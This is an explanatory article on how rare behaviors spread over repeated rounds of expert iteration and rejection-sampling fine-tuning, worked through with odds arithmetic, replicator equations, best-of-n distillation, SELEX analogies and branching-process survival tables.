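# How rare behaviors spread over repeated rounds of expert iteration

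## How the generate, filter and retrain loop works

Expert iteration trains a machine-learning model on the better examples of its own output. The model makes many attempts at a set of tasks, a filter discards the attempts that aren't good enough, and further training teaches the model to imitate the rest. The updated model then makes the next batch of attempts. Each pass through these steps is a round, and developers usually run a few rounds. For language models, the tasks are usually ones a program can grade, such as math problems with known answers or coding problems with unit tests.

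In its plain form, expert iteration trains a model only on its own attempts that passed a filter, with no outside examples of how to do the task. Even so, simple arithmetic suggests that a behavior seen in one attempt in a thousand can become the model's normal behavior if it passes the filter more often than the rest, because that advantage compounds from round to round. Real training departs from this arithmetic in several ways, many of which result from details of the loop.

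### One round on a counting task

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, ran the loop on a small scale. Each problem starts with a range of whole numbers, filters and transforms it in a few steps, and ends in a single integer. A made-up example is to take the numbers from 1 to 40, keep the multiples of 3, drop the even ones, and add up the rest, which gives 147. Chaudhry drew 192 attempts at each of 100 such problems from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight language model, for 19,200 attempts in total. Each attempt contained step-by-step working and a final answer. A checking program, the verifier, compared only the final answer with the correct one. Removing wrong answers and exact duplicates left 7,961 attempts, about 41%. Chaudhry then fine-tuned the model on these, which means training it further so that it was more likely to produce similar text.

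A single round like this is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). Repeating the round, each time sampling from the latest fine-tuned model, is called expert iteration.

Suppose that in one attempt in a thousand the model writes out the surviving numbers and checks each of them before adding. (This habit is hypothetical; Chaudhry did not track it.) Its share, p, is 0.001, or about 19 of the 19,200 attempts. Suppose also that attempts with this check reach the right answer 80% of the time, which is the behavior's pass rate, so about 15 of the 19 are kept. All other attempts pass about 41% of the time, so the relative pass rate, w, is 0.8 divided by 0.41, or a little over 1.9. The behavior's share of the kept attempts is 15 in 7,961, or close to 0.2%, so filtering has nearly doubled its share before any training. If the refit (the training step) then matches the kept attempts exactly,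 the next round starts from 0.2%.

The relative pass rate, w, is limited because no pass rate can exceed 1. If the other attempts pass 41% of the time, a behavior that always passes has a w of only about 2.4. The limit is higher on harder tasks, where the other attempts pass less often.

The calculation treats the 100 problems as one pool, which hides differences in difficulty. By Chaudhry's count, only 595 of the kept attempts came from the 34 hard problems, about 9% of the attempts at those problems, compared with 58% for the rest. A behavior that appears mostly on easy problems will therefore have a high pass rate even if it does nothing useful. Its share of the kept attempts goes up, but a model that fitted each problem's kept attempts separately would show it no more often than before. Testing whether a behavior helps requires comparing attempts at the same problem.

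### What counts as a behavior

A behavior can be anything one can mark as present or absent in an attempt, such as a solution method. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model translates informal program specifications into formal ones, and it can succeed either by writing a correct first draft or by repairing a failed one. Expert iteration added more repairs than correct first drafts to the training data.

The behavior that spreads may also be a matter of format. Chaudhry's verifier accepted a correct number anywhere in an attempt, yet after one round of RFT the fraction of sampled attempts with an explicit answer line rose from 77% to between 82% and 85%. The answer line was already common, so this result doesn't test the one-in-a-thousand case, but it does show that a trait can spread without the filter requiring it.

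The behaviors also include shortcuts that pass the filter, such as lucky guesses, which pass an answer check as easily as sound derivations do. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), a paper on training groups of language models to work together, describes an extra step to counter this, which looks for sequences of actions that reliably earn a good reward before picking the attempts to train on. Other behaviors are habits of reasoning. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that many correct solutions to medical exam questions contained redundant, repetitive steps. A model trained on the most repetitive correct solutions wrote longer answers and got fewer of them right than one trained on randomly chosen correct solutions.

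### Where the loop comes from

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Their expert was a tree search that ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. Their apprentice was a neural network that learned to predict the expert's choices. The trained network then guided the search, which made the expert stronger. In one test, the guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one. They argued that the pace of learning depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how closely the new apprentice comes to match it. In later versions for language models, the filter governs how far the expert is ahead, and retraining governs how closely the new apprentice matches it.

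Those versions dropped the search. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a six-billion-parameter language model write out its reasoning, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the process. For problems the model got wrong, STaR supplied the answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed. Accuracy on two-digit addition started below 1%, and after 16 rounds accuracy over the whole arithmetic task was 89.5%. The hints sped up the improvement, so filtering alone doesn't explain all of it. STaR also took only one attempt per problem, always choosing the most probable next word, so a one-in-a-thousand behavior would almost never appear in its samples.

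Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, applied the loop to machine translation. Translation has no simple check for correctness, so a learned model scored each output, and training used those above a threshold that rose in steps from 0.7 to as much as 0.99. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, returned to a yes-or-no check, using competition mathematics and introductory coding problems with 32 or 64 random samples per problem. With their version, ReST-EM, results in mathematics improved over several rounds. In coding, most of the gain came in the first round and the second made test results worse, which they attributed to overfitting on a small set of problems.

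*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes RFT as a standard way to train language-model agents. In its setting, an agent edits a code base and the filter keeps the runs whose final patch passes the tests. Other work still runs the loop over several rounds. *AuXSpec* reports three rounds, with the filter accepting between a third and a half of the attempts in each. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes two rounds for agents that act in continuous time, with a much stricter filter that kept 221 of 1,320 episodes in the first round.

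### Choices that change what spreads

Loops that all count as expert iteration can differ a good deal in their details.

| Loop | What passes the filter | Kept per problem | Other data mixed in | Each refit starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues (STaR) | correct answers | one at most | reasoning written with a hint | the original model |
| Gulcehre and colleagues (ReST) | scores above a threshold | all that pass | the original training data | the latest model |
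| Singh and colleagues (ReST-EM) | correct answers or passed tests | up to 10 | none | the original model |
| Chaudhry, three-round version | correct answers | all that pass | none | the latest model |
| Zhong and colleagues, standard loop | correct answers | all that pass | a small seed set | the original model |

The filter can be a correctness check, which judges each attempt separately, or best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n attempts. Under best-of-n, whether an attempt is kept depends on the others in its batch, and one is always kept, even if all of them are poor. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a softer variant, in which a higher score only makes an attempt more likely to be kept. Under this rule, a round with n candidates can multiply the probability of any given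 output by at most n.

Capping the number of attempts kept per problem, as ReST-EM does at ten, stops easy problems from filling the training set. If the kept attempts are chosen at random, the proportions of different behaviors within each problem stay the same on average, and the cap changes only how much each problem counts relative to the others.

Mixing reference data into the training set limits how far the model drifts, which is why Gulcehre and colleagues kept using their original data. It also slows the spread of rare behaviors. If half of the training set is reference data in which a behavior never occurs, the behavior's share of the training set is half its share of the kept attempts, which is enough to cancel a twofold advantage at the filter.

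How often the loop draws a fresh sample also matters. Chaudhry compared one round of 192 attempts per problem with three rounds of 64 on the same 73 problems, and accuracy was 3.2 percentage points higher with three rounds. Singh and colleagues found a similar difference on mathematics problems, where a single round with three times the usual number of solutions reached 40.3% and three ordinary rounds reached 41.9%. The differences are small but in the expected direction, because a bigger sample from the original model contains more examples of a rare behavior but not a higher share of them.

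Each round can retrain either the original model or the one produced by the previous round. Zelikman and colleagues retrained the original each time to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues tested both and found similar results on the coding problems they trained on, but clearly better results on a different coding benchmark when they restarted from the original.

Restarting from the original model resets the weights, but the attempts used to retrain it still come from the latest model. Those attempts contain the latest model's behaviors in whatever proportions the filter let through, and a full refit reproduces those proportions from either starting point. A behavior that had reached 5% of attempts therefore does not fall back to 0.1%. Restarting removes only what the kept attempts do not display. With a partial refit, restarting leaves the model somewhere between the original and the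 data in every round, whereas a loop that carries its weights forward keeps the changes from earlier rounds.

Developers rely on this kind of inheritance, in which behavior passes from one model to another through training data. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 partly by training a fresh copy of its base model on some 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which credits DeepSeek with the approach, describes a similar step for a model that handles images and physical tasks. A version that had gone through reinforcement learning made four attempts at each question. Filtering, which included checking the answers, left about a million examples, and the developers then trained a clean checkpoint on them. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a repeating cycle in which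 the trained model's answers replace existing ones where they score higher, a new starting model learns from the improved data, and reinforcement learning begins again.

### Policy gradients and GRPO

The reinforcement learning in those pipelines also starts from sampled attempts and a reward, but it updates the model differently. A policy gradient method raises or lowers the probability of each sampled output according to how far its reward is above or below a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected reward. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that STaR comes close to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and no baseline. Wrong attempts contribute nothing to that update, which has the same effect as filtering them out.

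The variant that matters most here is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight attempts is correct, the average reward is 0.125, the correct attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each wrong one gets about −0.4. If seven are correct, each correct attempt gets only about 0.4 and the wrong one gets about −2.6. If all eight are correct, or all wrong, the group has no effect on the model. RFT, by contrast, reinforces every correct attempt equally and never penalizes a wrong one.

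### Measuring success over several attempts

To see what a loop does to a model, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over problems. For one problem it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

where p stands, in this formula only, for the chance that a single attempt is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give three coding problems on which their model's chance of success per attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts the chances become nearly 1, 0.84 and 0.05, so pass@10 over the three is about 63%. The order of operations matters. Averaging the three single-attempt chances first gives 0.36, and putting that into the formula yields almost 99%, because the average hides the problem that the model hardly ever solves.

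In practice nobody knows p exactly. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 attempts per problem and counted the c correct ones. They then computed the chance that k attempts picked from the 200 would include at least one correct attempt, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Putting the observed fraction c/n into the simpler formula gives a biased estimate.

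Rare behavior shows up in pass@k long before it shows up in pass@1. If a model can solve a problem only with a method it uses once in a thousand attempts, and the method always works, pass@1 is 0.1% and pass@1,000 is 63%.

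## How repeated rounds turn one in a thousand into a majority

How long a one-in-a-thousand behavior takes to become the majority depends mostly on w, its pass rate relative to that of other attempts. Suppose attempts with the behavior pass the filter 80% of the time and all others pass 40% of the time. For each attempt with the behavior, there are 999 others before the filter and about 500 after it.

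The ratio p/(1 − p) is the behavior's odds. Filtering multiplies the top of that ratio by the behavior's pass rate and the bottom by the pass rate of the other attempts, so it multiplies the odds by w, which is 2 here. After a full refit the next batch of attempts has the same odds as the kept ones, and the next filter multiplies them by w again. So

odds after t rounds = w^t × starting odds

and the share is the odds divided by one plus the odds. A share of 0.001 means odds of 1 to 999, which makes the behavior a majority as soon as w^t exceeds 999.

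| Relative pass rate, w | Share after 3 rounds | Share after 5 rounds | Rounds to a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.13% | 0.16% | 73 |
| 1.5 | 0.34% | 0.75% | 18 |
| 2 | 0.79% | 3.1% | 10 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 20% | 7 |
| 10 | 50% | 99% | 3 |

With w = 2, the share rises from 0.1% to 3% in the first five rounds and from 3% to 51% in the next five, even though selection works the same way throughout and doubles the odds every round. The early spread is hard to see in the overall pass rate, which in the example above starts at 40%, is only 41% after five rounds, and reaches 60% after ten.

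Many published loops stop after two or three rounds. The table shows that a one-in-a-thousand behavior can become a majority that quickly only if w is large, which requires a task where most other attempts fail. The filter in *AuXSpec* accepted at least a third of the attempts, so w could not have been much above 3, and three rounds at w = 3 raise a one-in-a-thousand behavior to less than 3%. On Chaudhry's hard problems, about 9% of attempts passed, so a behavior that always worked would have a w of 11 and would reach a majority in three rounds.

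In the extreme case, only outputs that show the behavior pass the filter. The kept set then consists entirely of such outputs, and one round is enough to make the behavior a majority, provided the sample contained it.

### The same rule in biology and statistics

Biologists know this rule as the discrete replicator equation, a basic model of natural selection:

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

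*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives the replicator equation, in which each type's share of the population is multiplied every generation by its fitness divided by the population's average fitness. Fitness is the average number of descendants that an individual of a given type leaves. In expert iteration, the population is the set of attempts the model would make, a type is a behavior, and fitness is the pass rate. Refitting acts as heredity because it makes the next batch resemble the attempts that passed. With two behaviors, dividing one equation by the other cancels the average, so each round multiplies the odds of one behavior over the other by the ratio of their pass rates.

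With more than two types, the average matters. A behavior gains share only while its pass rate is above the current average, so one that passes 60% of the time spreads when the average is 40% and declines once the average has climbed past 60%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a noisy equation of the same form for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and draws the same conclusion: training can push down a strategy that gives correct answers if it applies less generally than its competitors. (Ordinary gradient steps don't follow the replicator equation exactly, as *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) points out, and neither do partial refits.)

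Shalizi was interested in Bayes's rule, which has the same form. A round with a full refit is exactly a Bayesian update in which passing the filter is the evidence, because the behavior's share of the kept attempts is the probability that an attempt shows the behavior given that it passed. Shalizi also observes that such updating is selection without variation, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero. Language models give some probability to almost any text, so almost no behavior has a probability of exactly zero. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask whether a behavior turns up within a realistic number of samples, and they treat rare behaviors that do as already within the model's reach.

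The heredity part of the analogy, like the odds rule, assumes that the model learns the habit of using a behavior from the kept attempts while the behavior's chance of success stays the same. If the refit instead reproduced those attempts word for word, and the next round used the same problems, every attempt would pass. All behaviors would then have the same pass rate, and selection would stop after one round.

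There is some evidence that training works this way. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) treats answering a question as two steps, choosing a reasoning pattern and then carrying it out. In its reinforcement-learning experiments, the success rates of individual patterns often stayed stable during training. Its explanation is that a model learns which pattern to use much more easily than it learns to execute a pattern better. Stable success rates are close to the assumption of a constant w, but these experiments used reinforcement learning, and the rates were not always stable.

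*Select and Improve* (2026) finds that training improves strategies as well as choosing among them. No single strategy took over in its experiments. Instead, the model learned to use different strategies for different types of problem, so the odds rule applies to each type separately. Suppose a behavior triples the pass rate on a fifth of the problems and halves it on the rest, and all problems are otherwise equally hard. If the model can distinguish the two kinds, it ends up using the behavior only on that fifth, for an overall share of 20%. If it can't, the average w is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, and the behavior doesn't spread.

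### When only the best of several attempts survives

Best-of-n follows different arithmetic. Take a behavior that always outscores everything else. It loses a batch only if none of the n attempts shows it, so its share of the winners has the same form as pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^n. In the next round the share of other attempts is already (1 − p)^n, and the filter raises that to the power n again. After t rounds the share is

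1 − (1 − p)^(n^t)

With n = 5 and a starting share of 0.1%, the share after each round is 0.5%, 2.5%, 12%, 46% and 96%. It grows almost fivefold per round early on. The odds grow even faster at the end, rising about 25-fold between the fourth round and the fifth.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, built a training method on the general version of this identity. Best-of-n training, or distillation, teaches a model to produce in one try what it would otherwise get by drawing n samples and keeping the best. Assuming a strict ranking of outputs, they gave an exact formula for the result. In simplified form, it says that the chance a given output wins is the chance that all n samples rank at or below it, minus the chance that all n rank strictly below it. Doing best-of-n again on the new model is the same as doing best-of-n² on the original, because picking the best of n outputs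 that were each the best of n samples picks the best of all n² samples. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) adds that one round of distillation gets a model only as far as best-of-n of the model it started from.

Five rounds of best-of-5 thus match a single round of best-of-3,125, using 25 samples per prompt instead of 3,125. This is 125 times fewer samples, though it requires four extra training runs. It wouldn't work with a single prompt, because five samples would contain a one-in-a-thousand behavior only about once in 200 tries, and the other 199 would provide no example of the behavior to learn from.

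The saving comes from pooling prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the first round produces 50,000 attempts, of which about 50 show the behavior, and nearly all of those win their batches. Training on the 10,000 winners then has to teach the model to use the behavior half a percent of the time on every prompt, including those where it never appeared. If the model learned the behavior only for the 50 prompts where it had occurred, later rounds would not keep multiplying its rate. The identity also requires a full refit, independent samples and a ranking that stays fixed from round to round.

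Sessa and colleagues gave three reasons for preferring a small n repeated many times. As n grows, best-of-n sampling takes an impractical amount of compute, small errors in estimating an output's rank matter more, and a very large n eventually favors outputs that exploit flaws in the scoring model. Repetition doesn't remove the last problem. If five rounds of best-of-5 are equivalent to best-of-3,125, they favor the same flawed outputs. But repetition does allow developers to stop early, for example after round three.

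### How growth stalls

A behavior that always wins is a convenient but unusual case. Suppose a rare behavior scores better than 90% of the original model's attempts. Under best-of-5, its share rises from 0.1% to 0.33% in the first round. But that round also removes weak attempts, so the behavior faces stronger competitors even though its own score hasn't changed. By the formula of Sessa and colleagues, it now beats only 59% of them, and its share falls to 0.2% in the second round. After the third round, it appears in fewer than one attempt in a million.

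The same thing happens more gently with a correctness check. If w changes from round to round, the odds after t rounds are the starting odds multiplied by the value of w from each round. Suppose a behavior always passes 90% of the time, while the pass rate of the other attempts climbs from 30% to 45%, 60%, 75%, 82% and 86%. Then w falls from 3 to 2, 1.5, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.05. Their product is about 12.5, so the behavior's share after six rounds is 1.2%. With a constant w of 3, it would have been 42%. If w stayed at 1.05 from then on, the behavior would need another 90 rounds to reach a majority.

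Competing attempts can improve because training makes the model better at everything, the kind of improvement *Select and Improve* describes. They can also improve on average without any learning, because they are a mixture of methods and the filter removes the weaker ones first. In that case, the odds between two particular methods still change by a constant factor each round, but the odds between one method and all the others combined do not. How a rare behavior spreads therefore depends a good deal on how common its strongest competitor already is. If an equally good method already accounts for 10% of attempts, it will become the majority long before the rare one is common, and by then the rare one will have almost no advantage over the other attempts.

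Mixing reference data into the training set stalls growth in a different way. Let a be the fraction of the training set that comes from the original model, where the behavior still has its starting share of 0.1%. Only the remaining 1 − a reflects the filter, so while the behavior is rare its share changes by a factor of about (1 − a)w per round. It spreads only if

(1 − a)w > 1

If a fifth of the data comes from the original model (a = 0.2), w must exceed 1.25 for the behavior to become common. At lower values, the original model's data add a little of the behavior each round and selection amplifies it slightly, but its share soon levels off. When w is above 1.25, the behavior spreads until dilution by the original model's data cancels the gain from filtering. Its final share is then ((1 − a)w − 1)/(w − 1), ignoring the few examples of the behavior that the original model contributes.

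| w, with a = 0.2 | Share at which the behavior settles |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.17% |
| 1.25 | 2.8% |
| 1.5 | 40% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 70% |

Even a very large advantage can't get the share much above 80%, since a fifth of the data is fixed. The fixed data also slows growth. At w = 3, the behavior needs nine rounds to reach a majority, two more than without the reference data. More notably, raising w from 1.1 to 1.5 (the first and third rows of the table) raises the final share from practically nothing to 40%. A developer who mixes in old data to keep a model stable will therefore block weakly favored behaviors almost entirely but barely hinder strongly favored ones.

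Ferbach and colleagues proved part of this for filters that keep one of n candidates. When the reference fraction a is above (n − 1)/n, an output's probability can never exceed a/(1 − (1 − a)n) times its probability in the reference data. With two candidates and 60% reference data, that multiple is 3, so a one-in-a-thousand behavior never exceeds 0.3%, however good it is. The reason is the same threshold as before, with w replaced by n, the most that one round can multiply a share by.

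*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that under this condition the loop converges to a single distribution at a geometric rate, whatever the starting point. The paper also gives a formula for the final distribution when the pool of candidates is very large. With two types of output, the formula gives the shares in the table. It also applies to a pass-or-fail filter, which reweights outputs in the same way. The paper leaves open whether the loop always converges with few candidates and less reference data. That includes many practical settings, because with five candidates the proof requires more than 80% reference data.

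### What repeated selection leads to in the long run

The theory is more complete for training without reference data. Ferbach and colleagues made each candidate's chance of being kept proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward, to model people choosing their favorite among several generated images. As n grows, one round multiplies the probability of each output by e^r divided by the current average of e^r. This is the replicator equation again, and w for two outputs is e raised to the difference between their rewards.

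Selection is weaker when there are fewer candidates. Suppose a rare output's e^r is three times that of every other output. With n = 2, it is selected over an ordinary output three times in four, so its share grows 1.5-fold per round rather than threefold. Its share doubles with four candidates and grows 2.7-fold with twenty.

In the limit of many candidates, t rounds multiply each output's original probability by e^(tr), up to a constant, where r is the output's reward. The resulting distribution also solves a standard problem in reinforcement learning, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Ferbach and colleagues noted that t rounds correspond to β = 1/t, so more rounds weaken the penalty for moving away from the original model.

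Li and Liu worked out the odds between a rare behavior and a common one at the penalized optimum. The logarithm of the odds equals its starting value plus the difference in reward divided by β. Substituting β = 1/t gives the odds rule again. A behavior at odds of 1 to 999 needs a reward advantage of about 6.9β to become as likely as the common one, because the natural logarithm of 999 is about 6.9. With β = 0.1, the required advantage is 0.69, which corresponds to ten rounds at w = 2. Li and Liu use this to explain why training can seem to change a model's behavior suddenly, because a slightly larger reward gap or a slightly smaller β can be enough for one behavior to overtake the other. Real training runs may stop well short of the optimum, so the match between rounds and penalty strength describes the optimum more reliably than the results of actual training.

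How fast the loop improves depends on how much the outputs differ. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least the variance of e^r multiplied by (n − 1)/n and divided by the highest possible value of e^r. For a very large pool, Zhao and colleagues replaced that highest value with the current average, which gives a larger guaranteed gain. The same calculation works for pass rates. In the example at the start of this section, the behavior passes 80% of the time and everything else passes 40%. The first round raises the overall pass rate by only 0.04 percentage points, because nearly all attempts are alike. When half of the attempts show the behavior, one round adds almost 7 points. Once every attempt shows it, the attempts are alike again and progress stops. Ferbach and colleagues proved that in the long run the average of e^r always goes to its maximum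 and the variance to zero.

If the original model has some chance of producing the highest-reward outputs, repeated expert iteration converges to the original model restricted to those outputs. Lower-scoring outputs vanish, even those that are only slightly worse. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions to one another. If two equally good methods start at 0.1% and 0.01%, and nothing else is as good, they end up at about 91% and 9%, because the first was ten times as common at the start.

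In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, Ferbach and colleagues had a model generate 50,000 images per round and kept 2,500. The reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the image showed an airplane. Over ten rounds the model came to produce only airplanes, an example of the variance vanishing. But airplanes are one class in ten, so their share had to grow far less than a one-in-a-thousand behavior's would. A second run rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. Although this reward didn't target any particular class, the class proportions became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the training data were real images, the proportions stayed roughly even and the reward still rose for a while before leveling off.

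Zhao and colleagues later dropped the assumption that everyone judges by the same reward, allowing raters to be inconsistent and to disagree with one another. For a large pool, selection in their model depends on the average of e^r over raters, not the average of r. If raters disagree more about one kind of output than about others, that kind gets an advantage even when its average reward is the same, because e^r grows faster than r and high ratings therefore raise the average more than equally low ratings reduce it. If disagreement about a behavior is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and there is none about its rivals, w is 1.65. Such a behavior would go from one in a thousand to a majority in 14 rounds without being better liked on average.

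They also proved that without reference data, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can completely alter the long-run outcome. This instability matters less over a few rounds of training. A behavior with w = 1.01 eventually takes over and one with w = 0.99 eventually disappears, but the first needs almost 700 rounds to reach a majority.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, considered malicious raters, who make some fraction of the choices follow a false reward. They proved that the outcome depends on the covariance between the exponentials (e^r) of the false and true rewards. If the covariance is positive, the true reward keeps rising. If it is negative, the true reward may fall or oscillate, and adding real data is not enough by itself to prevent this.

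Their update formula also shows how a few malicious choices can spread a rare behavior. Suppose that 90% of choices are honest and favor the behavior half as much as its rivals, while the other 10% are malicious and favor it twenty times as much. At first its share grows by a factor of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.45, per round. It then levels off at around 15% rather than becoming a majority, because the malicious choices supply only a tenth of the data, however strongly they favor the behavior. Faults in an automatic filter could have the same effect. If the filter usually rejects a behavior but easily passes it on a small set of badly written problems, the behavior would spread quickly at first and then level off at a minority share.

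*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes countering the loss of variety by alternating the filter between conflicting rewards during retraining, and describes mixing in real data as only a partial remedy. Under the odds rule, a round at w = 3 followed by one at w = 1/3 leaves the odds where they started, but the model then doesn't fully optimize either reward.

### SELEX, the same arithmetic with molecules

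Chemists have run this kind of loop on molecules since 1990. The method, SELEX (systematic evolution of ligands by exponential enrichment), starts with a large library of random RNA or DNA strands. The experimenter mixes the library with a target such as a protein, removes the strands that don't bind, copies the ones that do, and repeats with the copies. Binding corresponds to the filter in expert iteration, and copying corresponds to the refit. According to *Inside the Black Box* (Komarova and Kuznetsov, 2019), a library of about 10^15 different strands is generally considered large enough, and a run typically takes 5 to 15 rounds. Some runs fail because no strand in the library binds, or because good binders get lost along the way.

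*Systematic evolution of ligands by exponential enrichment* (1990) reports one of the first of these experiments. It used an RNA that binds to a viral enzyme, with eight of its bases randomized to give 65,536 possible versions. After repeated rounds, two versions remained, the natural sequence and one that differed from it at four of the eight positions. The two bound the enzyme equally well, and the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues suggests that versions tied for first place would both remain.

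Wang, Rudzinski and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of Target Concentration and Background Binding on In Vitro Selection*, calculated the growth factor for each type of strand. It depends on the dissociation constant, which is lower for strands that bind more tightly. When the target is very scarce, a type's share grows by a factor equal to the pool's average dissociation constant divided by its own. In their simulated library, the average was 1,250 times that of a tight binder, so no round could enrich tight binders more than 1,250-fold. This limit is analogous to the ceiling on w, which also depends on how poor the competition is. Selection is weaker when the target is abundant. At the highest target concentration they tried, the first round enriched tight binders less than sevenfold, compared with 1,240-fold at the lowest.

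They then added background binding, the small fraction of strands that survive the wash without being attached to the target. The best possible enrichment in the first round was 1,153-fold when one unbound strand in a million got through, and about 61-fold when one in a hundred did. A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers similarly weakens selection. If a behavior gives the right answer 80% of the time and other attempts do so 1% of the time, w is 80 with a perfect checker, but it drops below 14 if the checker also passes 5% of wrong answers.

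In the simulations with low background, tight binders made up 25% of the pool after six rounds and 91% after eight. With high background, they had reached only 27% after ten. Given the spread of binding strengths that Wang and colleagues assumed, tight binders start out at roughly one strand in two trillion. If the first round's 1,153-fold gain had continued in the low-background run, they would have reached about half of the pool in four rounds. The gain shrank because every round removed the weakest binders, so the remaining competitors bound more tightly on average.

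*Prediction of protein–ligand binding affinity from sequencing data with interpretable machine learning* applies the replicator step to data from real SELEX experiments. It models each strand's frequency as its previous frequency times a factor that depends on binding, and uses sequencing counts to estimate how strongly strands bind. One could similarly estimate w for a language model's habits by measuring their shares in successive rounds.

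*Support Vector Machine Classification of Streptavidin-Binding Aptamers* reports figures for ten rounds of selection against the protein streptavidin. The share of winning strands went from 1% to 33%, 48%, 62%, 71%, 78%, 80%, 83%, 89% and 96%. The odds rose 49-fold between the first and second rounds, then by factors of 1.9, 1.8, 1.5, 1.4, 1.1, 1.2, 1.7 and 3.0. A classifier decided which strands counted as winners, and near 1% or 96% a few wrong labels change the odds considerably, so the first and last factors are the least reliable. The slowdown in the middle is harder to attribute to mislabeling. If the odds had kept rising 49-fold each round, the winners would have passed 95% by the third round instead of the tenth.

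## Whether a rare behavior survives chance in finite samples

The odds rule describes averages over very large samples. A real round draws a limited number of attempts, so a behavior with a share of 0.1% may turn up somewhat more or less often than expected, or not at all, in which case the filter cannot favor it.

### Samples with no example

If a behavior's share is p, a batch of M independent attempts contains no example of it with probability

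(1 − p)^M

If each attempt independently shows a behavior with probability p, a batch of N attempts contains no examples with probability (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001, a batch of 8,000 attempts contains eight examples on average, and only about one batch in 3,000 contains none. With 400 attempts, 67% of batches contain none. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, uses this formula for rare words in model-written text that later models are trained on.

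A rare behavior's survival also depends on its pass rate, because only examples that pass the filter reach the training data. If the behavior passes 80% of the time, 8,000 attempts yield 6.4 kept examples of it on average, and almost always at least one. If it passes 10% of the time, they yield 0.8 on average, and 45% of batches contain none. This is true even if all other attempts pass only 1% of the time, which gives the behavior a w of 10. On a hard task, a behavior can therefore have a strong advantage and still disappear, unless the batch is large.

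Most batches also cover many problems, and each problem has few chances to show the behavior. A group of eight attempts contains a one-in-a-thousand behavior 0.8% of the time. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) describes training models to recover from misleading earlier reasoning. Most groups in that training contained no recovery, so GRPO had little training signal except noise.

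### How a few examples multiply or die out

Suppose one of N attempts in the training data shows the behavior. After a full refit, the model shows it in one attempt in N. If the next round also keeps N attempts, it keeps w examples of the behavior on average. The number kept roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which is the usual one for counts of rare, independent events. With w = 1.1, the next round keeps no examples 33% of the time, one 37% of the time, and two or more 30% of the time.

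Mathematicians call this a branching process: each copy leaves a random number of copies, which do the same in turn. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, credits R. A. Fisher with bringing it into genetics, to study whether a single new mutation survives. J. B. S. Haldane then found the chance of eventual extinction. A line that starts from one copy dies out only if the lines of all its descendants do, so for Poisson numbers the extinction probability x is the solution below 1 of

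x = e^(−w(1 − x))

For w = 1.1 this gives x = 0.824, so a single copy survives about 18% of the time. For weak selection, Haldane also approximated the survival probability as 2s, where s = w − 1, which gives 20% here. Charlesworth remarks that students are often surprised that a mutation with a 10% advantage usually disappears, even from a very large population.

A behavior is more likely to survive if it starts with several copies rather than one. *Convergent Evolution During Local Adaptation to Patchy Landscapes* points out that copies behave almost independently while they are rare. The chance that the lines from eight copies all die out is therefore 0.824 to the eighth power, or 21%, which leaves a 79% chance that at least one survives.

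| w | One copy survives | Eight copies survive | Copies needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2% | 15% | 151 |
| 1.05 | 9% | 54% | 31 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 79% | 16 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 2 | 80% | over 99.9% | 2 |

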